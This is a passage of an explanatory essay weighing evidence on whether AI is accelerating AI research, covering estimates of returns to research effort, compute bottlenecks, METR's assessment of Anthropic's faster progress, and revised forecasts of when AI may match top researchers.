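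Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated *r* in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take two and a half years with an *r* of 3.6 and about 18,000 years with an *r* of 0.4. They gave a 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would achieve more than three years of ordinary progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would achieve more than ten.

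Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, the ratio of their growth rates is close to *r*. They assume that the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that methods also became about three times as efficient each year, so the ratio is about 1.

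Other estimates of progress in methods give different ratios. With the same growth in effort, the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found gives a ratio of 0.4, and the 2.1-fold gain from Gundlach and colleagues gives 0.7. The sixfold gain from Ho and colleagues gives 1.6, and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold gives 2.1. Researchers can't say whether AI research is above or below the threshold until they know how fast methods have been improving.

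### The compute bottleneck

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10 percent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this would slow them depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, each input needs the other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output is

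1 / (½ × 1/*L* + ½ × 1/*C*)

where *L* is research labour and *C* is compute, both relative to today. If *C* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the term with *L* disappears and output reaches 2. Unlimited labour would only double it.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Output at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
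| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Even an elasticity of 1 makes a runaway much harder. Doubling labour then raises research speed by only 41 percent, so in the basic model *r* has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last.

When labour only doubles, the three elasticities give almost the same output, so it is hard to tell them apart using past data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the mix of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted total research compute, which would let AI researchers largely make up for a shortage of chips. It fell to near zero when they assumed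 that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, in which case extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 economics paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". The two results differ mainly over whether small experiments are good enough. Small experiments probably are good enough for many routine improvements, but they would have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

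### Better methods that wait for bigger machines

A new method may need more compute even after someone has found it. Economic models usually treat AI capability as the quality of the algorithms, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*. On that assumption, good enough algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues say the results from Gundlach's group show that the formula is wrong, and they offer an extreme alternative:

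capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose *T* is 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then builds a cluster twice as large, capability jumps from 100 to 400.

Fast AI researchers could find the missing insight but see little benefit until somebody built the cluster it needed. This would be a hardware overhang in reverse, with the insight arriving before the hardware. The leap would then appear to come from the extra compute, although it also depended on the insight.

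Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because their machines kept growing. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look instead for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories do now. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects, which could reach human level on a single gaming card, would be an extreme example of such a method.

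AI may also improve only some parts of the training process, and by Amdahl's law the other parts would soon limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect temporary "growth spurts". They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, as with the code that runs a finished model, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of resources to test.

### How strong the loop is now

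Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers base this calculation on their growth ratio of 1 and Epoch AI's data on how capability rises with compute.

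Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. The survey figure is probably also too high, so the loop seems to have been well below the threshold over this period. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising.

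This conclusion depends heavily on the growth ratio. If methods have been improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, so the same 9 percent would be enough.

An experiment by METR, the organisation that times people on software tasks, tested more directly whether AI agents can keep finding ideas. People and agents both tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. They seem to have found the easy improvements and then had trouble finding harder ones. METR measured the agents' progress in a single run, and it published the experiment in July 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

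Research judgement may be improving faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 chose better than the human researcher half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on such a loop. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

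METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

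The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

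Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore check that scores rose, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about why. METR is well placed to judge, but its 80 percent figure is still a guess.

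### Other explanations for the faster trend

Anthropic's late start on reasoning models could also explain why its progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credits AI research assistants for the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

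This would help explain why the speed-up is smaller when METR includes every developer, and METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. The explanation is less convincing for 2026, because METR looked at Anthropic's data on reasoning training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic did speed up because of an insight, but the industry already had it.

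In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted different lines to METR's graph and found that the scores also match a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration is a single step up to a new family of larger models. Mowshowitz notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue for a step with no change in the rate. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, because their scores kept rising steeply. But there are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from a step and how much from a faster rate.

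### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of research, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Progress in capability comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore need to do four to nine times as much work. Since they have also been using up the easy ideas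 faster, she puts the multiple now needed at perhaps ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly similar gain, about 12-fold, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa uses this figure to argue that work other than coding has not been a strict bottleneck. If the other work had taken up half of engineers' time and could not go any faster, code output could at most have doubled. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The argument also works only if the extra code is worth about as much as the old code.

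METR's figures also bear on the compute bottleneck. If the pace rose 1.9-fold and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI made methods improve about 2.4 times as fast, assuming again that compute and methods used to contribute equally. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could not produce that speedup, because it could at most double research output. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers would require methods to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is possible even with such a tight bottleneck.

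Cotra says that simple extrapolation from METR's results would bring superintelligence within a year. That requires the gains to keep compounding, and the reported gains may be too small. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If staff productivity gains rose from fourfold in April to 12-fold in November, while the index rose by about 17 points, productivity grew by roughly 7 percent per index point. This is about half the 15 percent threshold, though it would be borderline if methods have been improving tenfold a year. Both gains are self-reported, so the comparison is very rough.

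### Anthropic's threshold and the new forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report added that a factor of 2 was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the threshold.

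In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about what had already happened.

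The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts on the same day. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He was forecasting when an AI would be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November concerns a harder milestone, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Its authors all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

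They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecasts do not independently confirm METR's finding. If Anthropic's faster trend comes mostly from a late start on reasoning models, much of the reason for the change disappears.

### Whether new insights explain the faster pace

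METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and higher scores on them don't require a new idea about how thinking works. Developers could raise scores by writing more practice problems, choosing better data and fixing thousands of small inefficiencies. AI agents are good at all of this work and can speed it up, but it mostly consists of accumulating small improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities of this kind than in broad ones. AI could then improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at work whose results are hard to judge. But they also describe how narrow progress could lead to an insight. A system used only to raise test scores might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Sutskever and Byrnes think today's models lack something like this.

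The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that AI can produce original ideas when a computer can check them. An idea for a new kind of AI is much more expensive to check. Suppose a company has 1,000 such ideas, one of which would work at full scale, and can afford ten large tests. If it picks ten ideas at random, it has a 1 percent chance of finding the good one. AI researchers who think ten times as fast might produce 10,000 ideas, ten of them good, but ten random tests would still have about a 1 percent chance of finding one.

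Small tests would help if they could reliably eliminate nine-tenths of the bad ideas, because the chance of finding a good one would then rise to about 10 percent. They would do harm if the best ideas looked poor at small scale, which might happen, since the transformer had only a modest advantage there. If small tests are unreliable, the company needs more compute or better judgement about which ideas to test. The comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time is therefore more relevant to finding insights than the number of lines of code.

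AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced. Anthropic could say which changes contributed most to its faster progress since October 2025, whether a person or an AI proposed each one, and whether each was a new method or an improvement to an old one.
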